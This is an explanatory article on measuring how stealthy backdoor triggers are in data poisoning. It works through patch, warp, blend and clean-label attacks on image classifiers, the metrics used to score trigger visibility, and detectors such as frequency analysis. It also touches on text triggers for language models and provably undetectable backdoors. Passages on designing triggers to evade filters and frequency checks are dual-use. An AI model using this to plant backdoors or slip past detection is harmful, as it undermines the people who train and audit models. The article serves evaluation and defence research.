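# Measuring the stealth of backdoor triggers in data poisoning: visibility, complexity and consistency

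## Backdoor triggers, poisoned data and who might notice them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. An image classifier, for instance, begins as a large set of arbitrary numbers (its parameters, or weights), and training adjusts these numbers until the classifier's answers mostly match the labels on a big collection of pictures. Few developers can produce or check such a collection by themselves. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of companies that train classifiers to detect malicious software. These companies rely heavily on files that users submit, so anyone who can submit a file has a small influence on what the classifier learns.

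Crude poisoning makes a model worse in general, and its owner finds out at the first test. A backdoor attack instead leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged and adds a hidden rule that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels, a word, a sentence structure or a slight distortion of a whole image. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in image classifiers, and later researchers applied the idea to language models.

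Researchers usually use the word "stealth" when they discuss how likely someone is to notice a poisoning attack, but the word has several meanings. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers on poisoned language models in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that "stealthiness" could mean that the poisons are hard to detect, that the attacker poisons only a small share of the data, that the model still performs well on clean inputs, or that the poisoned examples have correct labels. An attack can have any one of these properties without the others.

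### A patch in the corner

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has a training set of 50,000 small colour photographs, in ten classes of 5,000 each. An attacker could pick 250 photographs that do not show birds, paste a black-and-white square of three by three pixels into one corner of each, and change their labels to "bird". Somebody else then trains a classifier on the whole set in the ordinary way. Because the altered pictures have little else in common, the easiest way for the training procedure to fit them is to associate the square with the label "bird". The trained classifier still labels an ordinary truck correctly, but it labels a truck with the square in the corner as a bird.

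This is essentially the attack Gu and colleagues used. They began with handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and then attacked a detector of American traffic signs, using a sticker. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

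The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 250 / 50,000 = 0.5%. If the attacker adds 250 patched copies and keeps the originals, as Gu and colleagues did, the set grows to 50,250 and the rate barely changes, to 0.498%. The choice of denominator matters more. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) states poisoning levels as shares of a single class, so its 6% is 300 images out of 5,000, or 0.6% of the whole training set. Because 6% in one paper and 0.6% in another may be the same number of images, it is safer to give the count as well.

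The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Turner and colleagues define it so as to leave out inputs that belong to the target class anyway:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a test image with true label $y$, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, $f$ is the trained model and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the attacker's target class. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them birds. When the target class is "bird", the evaluator sets the birds aside and adds the trigger to the other 9,000 images. If the model classifies 8,910 of these as birds, the ASR is 8,910 / 9,000 = 99%. With the birds included, a classifier with no backdoor would score close to 10% because it classifies real birds correctly.

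Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the model classifies 9,450 of the 10,000 unpatched test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 94.5%, which can be compared with the accuracy of the same network trained on unpoisoned data.

The test results in this example are made up, but they are close to real ones. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested a patch attack of this kind on a common image network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 94.7% without poison, 94.7% with 0.3% of the training set poisoned (150 images) and 94.5% with 5% poisoned (2,500 images). The ASR was 100% at both poisoning rates. When they retrained the poisoned network with different random seeds, accuracy varied by up to half a percentage point, so a drop of 0.2 points is not evidence of poisoning. Gu and colleagues had already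 concluded from their digit experiments that testing a model on held-out clean data is not enough to expose a backdoor. An attack must keep clean accuracy high to survive this most routine check, but high clean accuracy is little indication of whether the attack would survive any other.

A clean-label attack is one whose poisoned samples carry labels that a human would accept as correct. The patch example is not clean-label, because none of its 250 images shows a bird. Turner and colleagues found that patching only correctly labelled images, such as real birds, does not work. Even when they patched 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class, the attack passed 50% success for only one class out of ten. A classifier can recognise a bird by its shape, so it does not need to rely on the square. The attack became effective once they also altered the images to make them harder for the classifier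 to recognise, though people still accepted the labels. With 75 such images, it succeeded more than half the time on half of the classes.

Attacks that keep the correct labels thus tend to be less effective. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) states as a general rule that clean-label attacks need a higher poisoning rate and reach a lower success rate. One exception is Narcissus, a clean-label attack in Tajalli and colleagues' comparison, which reached a 98.9% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the set poisoned. At the same poisoning rate, however, it reached only 13.6% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs.

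Fendley and colleagues point out that papers treat a clean label, meaning one that is correct for the poisoned sample, as a yes-or-no trait and seldom ask anyone to label the poisoned samples. The usual argument is that if a person cannot see the change, the old label must still be correct. This assumption is reasonable for faint changes to pixels but much weaker for text, where inserting the word "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

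### Four chances to notice

A curator who inspects the training data has the first chance to notice the attack. The curator sees each picture with its label but normally has no clean original to compare it with. If the attacker added patched copies, though, the originals are still in the set, and a search for near-duplicates could pair them up. In the patch example, the label is easier to notice than the patch, because a truck labelled "bird" looks wrong even to someone who misses the nine odd pixels.

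The curator's main difficulty is the number of images. A random sample of 300 from the 50,000 would contain 1.5 poisoned images on average, and about a 22% chance exists that it would contain none. If the curator sampled only images labelled "bird", of which there are now 5,250, 250 of them poisoned, a sample of 300 would include about 14 poisoned images. Whether an attack "passes human inspection" therefore depends on which images people inspected as well as how the images look.

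An automatic filter can compare each of the 50,000 images with the rest. It has no clean counterparts either, though its operator may have a small trusted set from the same source. Turner and colleagues tried a deliberately simple filter. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, used it to score how badly each label fitted its image in a training set with 100 poisoned images out of 50,000, and inspected the worst fits by eye. The worst 300 included about 20 poisoned images, compared with an expected 0.6 in a random 300. That is a large gain for so little work, but about 80 poisoned images were outside the 300.

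This filter responds to the wrong label and would do much the same without the patch. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) therefore describes clean-label attacks as far harder to detect, because label checks have nothing to find. More elaborate filters look at how a model represents the images internally, but they too need some idea of what poisoned data looks like. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature. If many genuine bird photographs came from one agency that stamps a small square in the corner, a model would learn the same rule with no attacker involved. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and they build a working detector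 on that assumption.

The next opportunity comes after deployment, when a screen checks each input to the model. The screen has only a single picture and the model's answer to it, with no label or clean version of the picture, so it has to look for something odd in the picture or in the model's behaviour. A method called STRIP tests the model's behaviour by blending the incoming picture with clean ones and checking whether the answer stays suspiciously fixed. It needs a stock of clean pictures, but not the clean original of the incoming one.

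The trigger used at test time may look different from the one in the training set, in which case measuring only the training images doesn't show how conspicuous the attack is in use. Turner and colleagues trained models on a faint version of the square, at an amplitude of 16 on a scale of 255, and then tested them with both the faint and the full-strength version. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one succeeded essentially always. Narcissus also uses a stronger trigger at test time. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that its largest change to any pixel was three times as great at test time as in the poisoned training images.

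Finally, someone may audit the finished model. The auditor has the weights and can run the model on chosen inputs, but often has no access to the training data. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer in this position, who hands over the design of a network, gets back trained parameters and checks their accuracy on private test images. This customer never sees a patched training image, so the visibility of the patch makes no difference to the audit. Users of language models are often in the same position. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a common scenario in which a practitioner downloads a public dataset and an openly available model, then trains the model further on that dataset. The practitioner could act as a curator of the dataset but only as an auditor of the model.

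An auditor would naturally compare the suspect model with a clean model trained on the same data, but will rarely have one. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell which internal peculiarities are suspicious. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign detector that became active only when the trigger sticker was present. However, they found these neurons by comparing the network's average activity on clean images with its activity on images that carried the sticker, which required knowing what the sticker looked like.

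### Visibility, complexity and consistency

Three properties of the trigger affect all these inspections. Visibility is how much a triggered input differs, to a person or a filter, from its clean counterpart or from ordinary data. The two comparisons can give different results. Zhou and colleagues give examples of text triggers that an attacker puts in front of a film review. One is the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend." Its seven words are an obvious addition to anyone who has the original review, but they look ordinary among other film reviews. Another is the string "cf", which adds only two letters but looks out of place even to a reader who has never seen the original.

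Complexity is how much information it takes to specify the trigger, or the rule that activates it. The two-letter trigger "cf" is about as simple as a trigger can be. Zhou and colleagues show a much more complex one, an exam instruction rewritten in mock-archaic English that begins "Hark! Prithee". Readers would easily notice it, but its rule is a style of writing, which takes far more information to specify than a fixed string of two letters. A highly visible trigger can therefore be either simple or complex.

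Consistency is how similar the trigger is from one sample to the next. The corner patch is highly consistent, since every poisoned image has the same square in the same place. The archaic style is much less consistent, because each rewritten text uses different words. Consistency in this sense is unrelated to whether the label is right, although Turner and colleagues use "label-consistent" for what most authors call clean-label.

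It helps to distinguish visibility, complexity and consistency, because a trigger that people easily miss can be easy for a program to detect. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, one of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. A person looking through the digits could easily miss it, so its visibility is low. But it is also extremely simple and identical in every poisoned image, and Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is always dark in the clean images. A program that happened to test that pixel would therefore find every poisoned sample with no false alarms.

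Image warping produces a more complex and less consistent trigger than a square in a corner. The WaNet attack bends each picture very slightly, and Tajalli and colleagues found that the visible change is small. Specifying the trigger means describing how different regions of the image shift. The change to the pixels also depends on the picture, since shifting a patch of even blue sky alters almost nothing while shifting the edge of a wing alters a lot. The residual (the triggered input minus its clean counterpart) can therefore vary from image to image even when the bending rule stays the same.

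### What can be observed

None of these properties is stealth itself. Tajalli and colleagues distinguish between latent stealthiness, the ideal difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a benign one, and footprints, which are measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour. Latent stealthiness cannot be observed, because no finite list of metrics, visual checks and defences covers every way someone might look. The researchers searched for footprints in the inputs, in the model's internal representations (which they call the feature space) and in its parameters. In the patch example, the footprints would be the nine altered pixels, a tendency for the network's representations of patched trucks to lie apart from those of real birds, and perhaps a few channels that respond unusually strongly to the square. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks on four image datasets,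 and no attack had the smallest footprint in all three places.

An attack can leave a small footprint because it barely implanted a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues tested Adap-Patch, which is designed to keep triggered images from standing out in the feature space, on Imagenette with 0.3% of the data poisoned. It scored 0.106 on one measure of separation in that space, compared with 1.49 for the ordinary patch attack. But Adap-Patch worked on only 0.565% of triggered images, while the ordinary attack worked on 86.7%. A footprint reported without the attack success rate (ASR) is therefore close to meaningless.

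A model that shows no trace of a backdoor may still have one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a large class of networks, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor so that the backdoored and honestly trained models are statistically close, even when all the weights are visible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) had earlier described backdoored models that look exactly like honestly trained ones. Both results concern an attacker who runs the training. Someone who can only add 250 pictures to a dataset has much less control. The proofs do not make the corner patch any harder to find, but they do limit what an auditor can certify from the model alone.

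### Naming the inspector first

Almost every measure of a footprint uses information that an inspector would lack in practice. Tajalli and colleagues list what each of their measures requires. The measures of image distortion need the clean picture and the trigger. The measures of internal separation need clean data, the model's activations, and either the trigger or a list of which training samples are poisoned. Only one measure, an upper bound on how strongly each channel in the network can amplify its input, needs only the weights. These requirements are reasonable for a benchmark, where the evaluator made the attack and has both the clean and poisoned versions of everything. Tajalli and colleagues say that they built their metrics for offline evaluation, and that a defender who doesn't know the trigger or which samples are poisoned could not use them to detect an attack. It is therefore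 a mistake to treat a score computed from a clean original as a forecast of what a curator without the original will notice.

Before choosing a measure, an evaluator should write down who inspects and what material they inspect, including any clean material they have for comparison. In the corner patch example, a curator inspects labelled training images without their originals, so the test should include the wrong labels as well as the square. If the inspector is a screen at run time, the evaluator should measure triggered inputs at the strength the attacker would use. For a customer who receives only the trained weights, the difference between a patched image and its original is irrelevant, and the evaluation has to look for traces of the backdoor in the model.

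## Measuring how visible a trigger is in an image

Most measures of a trigger's visibility start from the residual, $T(x) - x$, where $x$ is the clean image and $T(x)$ is the triggered one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so its residual contains 3,072 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), each of these numbers lies between −1 and 1. The measures differ in how they reduce them to a single score.

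### Adding up the changes

Write $\delta_i$ for the $i$-th number in the residual and $n$ for how many numbers there are. The simplest scores are three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The l1 norm is the total amount of change. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, treating each as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Because the l2 norm squares every change before adding, one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change.

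Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes, and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts that average on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2 \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, here 1. Unlike with the other measures, a higher PSNR means a smaller change, and ten more decibels (dB) mean a tenth of the squared error. For any one picture, the l2 norm, MSE and PSNR rank a set of triggers identically because each is a function of the same sum of squares, so reporting all three gives no more evidence than reporting one.

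The relative size, $\|T(x) - x\| / \|x\|$, is the norm of the residual divided by the norm of the clean image. It is usually easiest to interpret when both norms are l2.

Suppose an attacker brightens a dark 3 × 3 corner patch from 0.1 to 0.9 in all three channels, which changes 27 numbers by 0.8 each. A second attacker adds 0.02 to every number in the picture, about five steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Suppose also that the clean picture has an l2 norm of 27.7, which corresponds to a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5.

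| Measure | 3 × 3 patch, changed by 0.8 | Whole picture, changed by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 27 × 0.8 = 21.6 | 3,072 × 0.02 = 61.4 |
| l2 | 0.8 × √27 = 4.16 | 0.02 × √3,072 = 1.11 |
| l-infinity | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| MSE | 0.0056 | 0.0004 |
| PSNR | 22.5 dB | 34.0 dB |
| Relative size (l2) | 15% | 4% |

The patch is smaller than the uniform change by a factor of nearly three in the l1 norm, but the uniform change is less visible by every other measure. Most people would notice a bright square in a dark corner and miss a slight brightening of the whole picture, so the l1 norm ranks the two changes in the wrong order here.

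The other measures rank the triggers correctly partly by chance, because the order depends on the strengths chosen. If the second attacker added 0.075 instead of 0.02, the uniform change would have the same l2 norm and PSNR as the patch. A stronger uniform change would score worse than the patch, even though the image might still look like a photograph taken on a brighter day.

Relative size also depends on the picture to which the patch is added. On a darker picture with half the norm, the same patch would have a relative size of 30% instead of 15%. This may be reasonable, since a bright square stands out more in a dark scene, but evaluators who use different photographs can get different numbers for the same trigger. PSNR avoids this by comparing the error with the maximum possible pixel value rather than with the picture's content.

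### Where the changes fall

Shuffling the values in the residual changes none of these scores. The 27 changed values score the same whether they form a square or are scattered across the picture. Likewise, adding 0.02 everywhere gives the same norms as adding and subtracting 0.02 in a fine chequerboard, though the first changes the brightness and the second adds a texture.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of this. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025), in *3S-Attack*, use it alongside PSNR. Their formula amounts to a product of two fractions, one that compares the brightness of the two pictures and one that compares their patterns of light and dark:

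$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

where $y$ is the triggered picture, $\mu$ stands for mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ for variance (how much the pixel values spread around their mean) and $\sigma_{xy}$ for the covariance of the two pictures. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical pictures score 1. Software commonly applies the formula to small windows and averages the results, so the score depends on where in the picture the change falls.

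SSIM also accounts for how well existing texture hides a change, as the chequerboard example shows. With the usual constants, $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$, a uniform shift of 0.02 in a window with mean brightness 0.5 leaves the variance unchanged and gives an SSIM of 0.999. The chequerboard leaves the mean unchanged but adds 0.0004 to the variance. Its SSIM is 0.0009 / (0.0004 + 0.0009) = 0.69 in a perfectly flat window, such as clear sky, and about 0.995 in a busy window with a variance of 0.04, such as foliage. This roughly matches what people see, since fine noise is more visible on a smooth surface than in texture.

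Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) goes further from the pixels. It passes both pictures through a fixed image network and compares the network's internal responses:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{\phi}_l(x)_{hw} - \hat{\phi}_l(y)_{hw}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

At layer $l$ the network has a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions, each with a list of responses, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length 1 (the hat in the formula), subtracts one picture's list from the other's, weights the channels by $w_l$ and adds up the squares. It then averages over positions and sums over layers. A score of 0 means no difference. The weights are fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted images looked closer to an original, so LPIPS is the most directly connected to human sight of these measures. The network is separate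 from the model under attack. Tajalli and colleagues use AlexNet, an older image classifier.

An attacker can also train a trigger to score low on a perceptual measure. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a penalty that sums the differences in direction between the clean and triggered images' features at several layers of a fixed network. Such a trigger will probably also score low on closely related measures such as LPIPS. The evaluator then learns little from LPIPS and should add a measure of a different type.

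### Distortion in real attacks

The comparison by Tajalli and colleagues includes all of these scores except relative size. The table shows four of its attacks on CIFAR-10. BadNets is the patch attack of Gu and colleagues. DFBA also uses a patch, but its attacker edits a trained model instead of poisoning data. WaNet slightly warps the image, and Blend faintly overlays a second image on it.

| Attack | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
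|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| DFBA | 13.5 | 2.99 | 0.844 | 25.3 | 0.992 | 0.0017 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 1.42 | 0.173 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |
| Blend | 230 | 4.92 | 0.191 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |

BadNets and WaNet show the same pattern as the worked example. The BadNets patch has less than a third of WaNet's l1 norm, but WaNet has smaller l2 and l-infinity norms and a PSNR almost 6 dB higher. Their LPIPS scores, however, are nearly equal.

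Blend shows that l-infinity can mislead. Its largest pixel change averages 0.191, far less than with the patches, but it changes nearly every pixel and ranks last on all the other measures in the table. DFBA and BadNets score almost the same on every pixel-level measure, but DFBA does better on both SSIM and LPIPS, so an evaluator who computed only norms would miss the difference.

The scores also depend on resolution. On Imagenette, where Tajalli and colleagues scaled the photographs to 80 × 80 pixels, DFBA's fixed-size trigger again has an l1 norm of 13.5, but its PSNR rises from 25.3 to 33.1 dB. Almost all of this gain comes from the denominator of the MSE. An 80 × 80 picture has 6.25 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one, and spreading the same squared error over more values adds 10 log₁₀(6.25) ≈ 8 dB. The patch may well be harder to spot because it covers a smaller share of the picture,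 but the attacker did nothing to hide it.

BadNets has almost the same PSNR on both datasets (25.8 and 26.0 dB), but its l1 norm grows from 13.2 to 73.3, as one would expect if the patch grows with the image. Whether a patch attack becomes less visible at higher resolution therefore depends on how the patch is scaled, which papers can easily leave out.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs, the gap between BadNets' patch and WaNet's warp disappears. BadNets has a PSNR of 26.53 dB and WaNet 26.58 dB. Their l2 norms (4.99 and 4.94) and LPIPS scores (0.0415 and 0.0403) are also close, and BadNets has the better SSIM, 0.96 against 0.93. Yet the BadNets patch is visible, while WaNet's warp was meant to be imperceptible. Either the warp is easier to see on these pictures than on CIFAR-10 or the measures don't capture the difference, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

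### Why "invisible" has no agreed cut-off

Recent papers mostly assume that there is a numerical threshold for calling a trigger invisible, but they don't specify it. For example, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger as a function that moves an input by at most $\varepsilon_1$ under some distance measure and produces the target label with high probability. They say only that $\varepsilon_1$ is a small positive constant, and they don't specify the distance measure.

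The definition is easy to apply to Blend. If the attacker mixes in a second picture at strength $\alpha$, no pixel can change by more than $\alpha$, which bounds the l-infinity norm of the change. Abad and colleagues concede that for spatial transformations such as WaNet, one cannot always name a distance under which the change is small.

A small example shows the difficulty with warping. Suppose a 32 × 32 picture has a vertical edge between a dark region (0.2) and a bright one (0.8), and a warp moves the edge sideways by one pixel. In each of the 32 rows, one pixel changes by 0.6 in three channels, so 96 values change. The l2 norm of the change is 5.9 and the PSNR is 19.5 dB, which is worse than the 22.5 dB of the bright corner patch. But a person without the original would have no reason to think the edge was in the wrong place.

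Yin and colleagues describe their triggers as imperceptible based on PSNR and SSIM scores. Their PSNRs range from 30.8 dB on photographs of animals to 46.0 dB on handwritten digits. If the lowest of these values were used as a cut-off for the measurements by Tajalli and colleagues, WaNet would be classified as invisible on CIFAR-10 (31.5 dB) but visible on CIFAR-100 (30.2 dB), which has images of the same size but more classes. The same cut-off would classify DFBA's patch as visible on CIFAR-10 and invisible on Imagenette.

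An attack can meet a strict limit on one measure of visibility and fail a loose limit on another. In Narcissus's poisoned training images on CIFAR-10, the l-infinity norm, which measures the largest pixel change, is 0.0627, or 16 steps out of 255. This is about a thirteenth of the value for BadNets. But the change covers most of the picture, and its PSNR is 24.2 dB, lower than that of the BadNets patch.

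PSNR and SSIM also conflict within a single study. On the animal photographs, Yin and colleagues report a PSNR of 29.6 dB for WaNet and 23.3 dB for BppAttack, which slightly reduces the range of colours in a picture. WaNet is less visible by PSNR, but its SSIM is only 0.452, compared with 0.966 for BppAttack.

Even if researchers agreed on a measure and a threshold, they would also need to agree on how to run the attack. Yin and colleagues report a PSNR of 20.1 dB for BppAttack on CIFAR-10, while Tajalli and colleagues report 40.5 dB for an attack of the same name on the same dataset. These figures correspond to typical pixel changes of about 25 and 2.4 steps out of 255, respectively. WaNet's PSNR is similar in the two studies (30.0 and 31.5 dB), but its SSIM is 0.773 in one and 0.978 in the other. Different attack settings or measurement code could produce gaps like these. A score copied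 from another paper is therefore a poor baseline, and recomputing every attack's score with the same code is safer.

It is most defensible to report several scores, including at least one pixel-level measure and one perceptual measure, without declaring the trigger visible or invisible. The scores should be accompanied by the image resolution, the pixel scale, the trigger's settings, the attack success rate, and whether the images are poisoned training samples or triggered test inputs.

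### Looking at frequencies instead of pixels

Any picture is also a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies describe abrupt ones, such as the edge of a leaf or a speck of noise. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, computes how much of each pattern a picture contains. For one colour channel of an $N \times N$ picture, and up to a scaling constant,

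$$F(u,v) \propto \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} x(i,j)\,\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{2N}\,\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{2N}$$

The coefficient $F(u,v)$ gives the strength of a wave that completes $u$ half-cycles down the picture and $v$ across it. The transform loses no information. It is useful because photographs have a predictable spectrum, in which most of the energy is at low frequencies and the energy falls steeply as frequency rises.

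The transform is also linear, so the spectrum of a triggered picture is the clean picture's spectrum plus the residual's. A small addition at high frequencies can stand out because a clean photograph has little energy there. In the earlier examples, adding 0.02 to every pixel changes only the coefficient for the overall average, $F(0,0)$. The chequerboard with the same norms puts most of its energy at the highest frequencies, and a small square spreads its energy across many frequencies because its edges are sharp.

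Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, compared the average frequency spectra of clean images with those of images containing one of eight kinds of trigger, including patches, watermarks, blended images and faint optimised noise. Every trigger left strong high-frequency traces, but for different reasons. Patches have sharp edges, while blending two unrelated photographs makes neighbouring pixels less alike. When an image generator produces the trigger, such as an artificial smile on a face, the traces come from how the generator enlarges its internal picture.

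They then trained a detector without any examples of real triggers. They damaged copies of clean images by adding random blocks, noise, shadows or faint traces of other images, and trained a classifier to tell the clean and damaged images apart by their DCT spectra. They tested it on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of which carried a trigger absent from its training. For comparison, they trained another detector on pixels instead of spectra.

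The frequency detector caught 90.5% of pictures with the BadNets square, and the pixel detector caught 1.4%. For noise that an attacker had optimised under an l2 limit, the rates were 99.99% and 56.5%. The results for noise are better evidence that frequency analysis exposes what people miss, because a person would see the white BadNets square without any transform. The pixel detector's 1.4% rate on the square therefore reflects a weakness in that detector rather than low visibility.

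Zeng and colleagues report an average detection rate of 98.5% across triggers and datasets. The false alarm rate matters as much to a curator, and we can calculate it from their accuracy figures because half of the test pictures were clean. On CIFAR-10 it was about 2.3%. In the training set from the patch example, with 250 poisoned pictures among 50,000, a detector with these error rates would flag about 226 poisoned pictures and 1,144 clean ones. A person would still have to check 1,370 pictures, but about one in six would be poisoned, compared with one in 200 in the full set.

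The detector raised far more false alarms on a different dataset. Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and then applied it to German traffic signs, where it still caught 99.6% of pictures with the BadNets square. Its overall accuracy was only 68.2%, which means it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Tuning reduced the false alarm rate to about 17%, but the detection rate for Blend fell from 96% to 46%. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it does depend on clean data similar to the data being inspected.

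An attacker who knows about frequency checks can avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues designed "smooth" triggers that leave no high-frequency traces. They found that blurring an existing trigger did not give a satisfactory success rate, so they had to search for triggers that were both smooth and effective. They also report that a detector trained on strong smooth triggers could recognise weaker ones that were not in its training data. There is less reason to expect a detector trained only on sharp-edged damage to work on smooth triggers.

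In their review, Yin and colleagues describe a later defence by Hammoud and colleagues that groups pictures by their frequency responses without knowing the trigger's shape or the target label, as well as several attacks that operate directly on the spectrum. Triggers made this way can still be easy to see. FIBA, one such attack, had a PSNR of only 15.5 dB on CIFAR-10 in Yin and colleagues' tests. In preliminary experiments with their own attack, they noticed that editing the spectrum alone could leave unnatural marks in the picture, so they added a limit on pixel changes. To claim that a trigger has low visibility in both the pixels and the spectrum, an evaluator has to measure both.

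### Asking people

All the scores so far are substitutes for human judgement, and Tajalli and colleagues list this among the limits of their own study. Claims about visibility sometimes rest on assumptions about human vision. For example, Yin and colleagues describe BppAttack as relying on people's insensitivity to small differences in colour. This is plausible, but whether people notice the differences depends on how large they are and what surrounds them.

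A test with human viewers can directly check a claim about a trigger's visibility, provided the viewers work under the same conditions as the person who would inspect the data. Showing the clean and triggered pictures side by side measures whether people can tell them apart. A curator without the originals has a harder task, so a test for that case should mix triggered pictures with clean ones and show them one at a time. Viewers who know they are looking for a slight warp will do better than viewers told to find "anything odd". Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture could also change the result, because a patch of three pixels is tiny at the original size but easy to see when the picture fills a screen.

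The report should give both the share of triggered pictures and the share of clean pictures that viewers flagged. If people flag 80% of triggered pictures and 70% of clean ones, they are suspicious of most pictures and have barely detected the trigger. The number of judgements also limits what a test can show. A viewer who guesses on 50 pictures, with an even chance of being right on each, will get 25 right on average and 32 or more about 3% of the time. A score of 28 is little evidence that the viewer saw the trigger, but it is also weak evidence that the trigger is invisible, since a viewer with a modest ability to see it could easily get the same score. Adding viewers helps, but if they all see the same few pictures, the result may depend more on those pictures than on the trigger.

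### Sound and tables

Audio has close counterparts to the image measures. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, list three: signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), mel-cepstral distortion and perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ). SNR compares the power of the clean recording with the power of the added sound, and in decibels it is the relative size in another form:

$$\text{SNR} = -20 \log_{10} \frac{\|T(x) - x\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

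A residual with a relative size of 15% corresponds to an SNR of 16.5 dB, and a residual of 4% corresponds to 28 dB. Like the image norms, SNR does not account for what the change sounds like. Mel-cepstral distortion compares the broad shape of the two recordings' spectra on a pitch scale modelled on hearing. PESQ estimates the quality rating listeners would give to the altered speech.

A good score on these measures suggests that the trigger is hard to hear, but an audio trigger can also be stealthy because it sounds ordinary. A cough or a passing car would greatly lower the SNR without making anyone suspicious.

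A trigger's visibility is harder to measure in a table, where a row describing a patient or bank customer mixes numbers in different units with categories such as occupation. An l2 norm over the raw values would be larger for a change of 500 dollars in income than for a change of 40 years in age. Dividing each numeric column by its typical spread helps, but there is no obvious distance between categories such as "nurse" and "farmer".

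The attack in *CatBack* turns categories into numbers according to how often they occur. In one of its examples, two categories with 50 rows each become 0 and 0.01, one with 30 rows becomes 0.41 and one with 20 rows becomes 0.61. These numbers are convenient for computing a trigger, but the distance between two of them reflects how much the categories differ in frequency, not in meaning.

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek state that researchers have no accepted measure of imperceptibility for tabular data. They suggest that a measure would need to cover both how similar each altered value is to the original and whether the relations between columns still hold. For example, an age of 9 and a marital status of "widowed" are each common enough in a census, but a row with both would look wrong to anyone. The relations between columns are harder to assess because they differ from one dataset to the next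 and it may take a specialist to know them.

Without such a measure, an evaluator can at least run ordinary outlier detectors on the poisoned table. The same researchers did this on a table of about 26,000 census records, 520 of which were poisoned. One detector, Isolation Forest, flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. Another, DBSCAN, flagged 94 of the poisoned rows (18%) and 14,204 of the clean ones (56%), so a row it flagged was less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random.

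## Measuring how visible a trigger is in text, by score and by human readers

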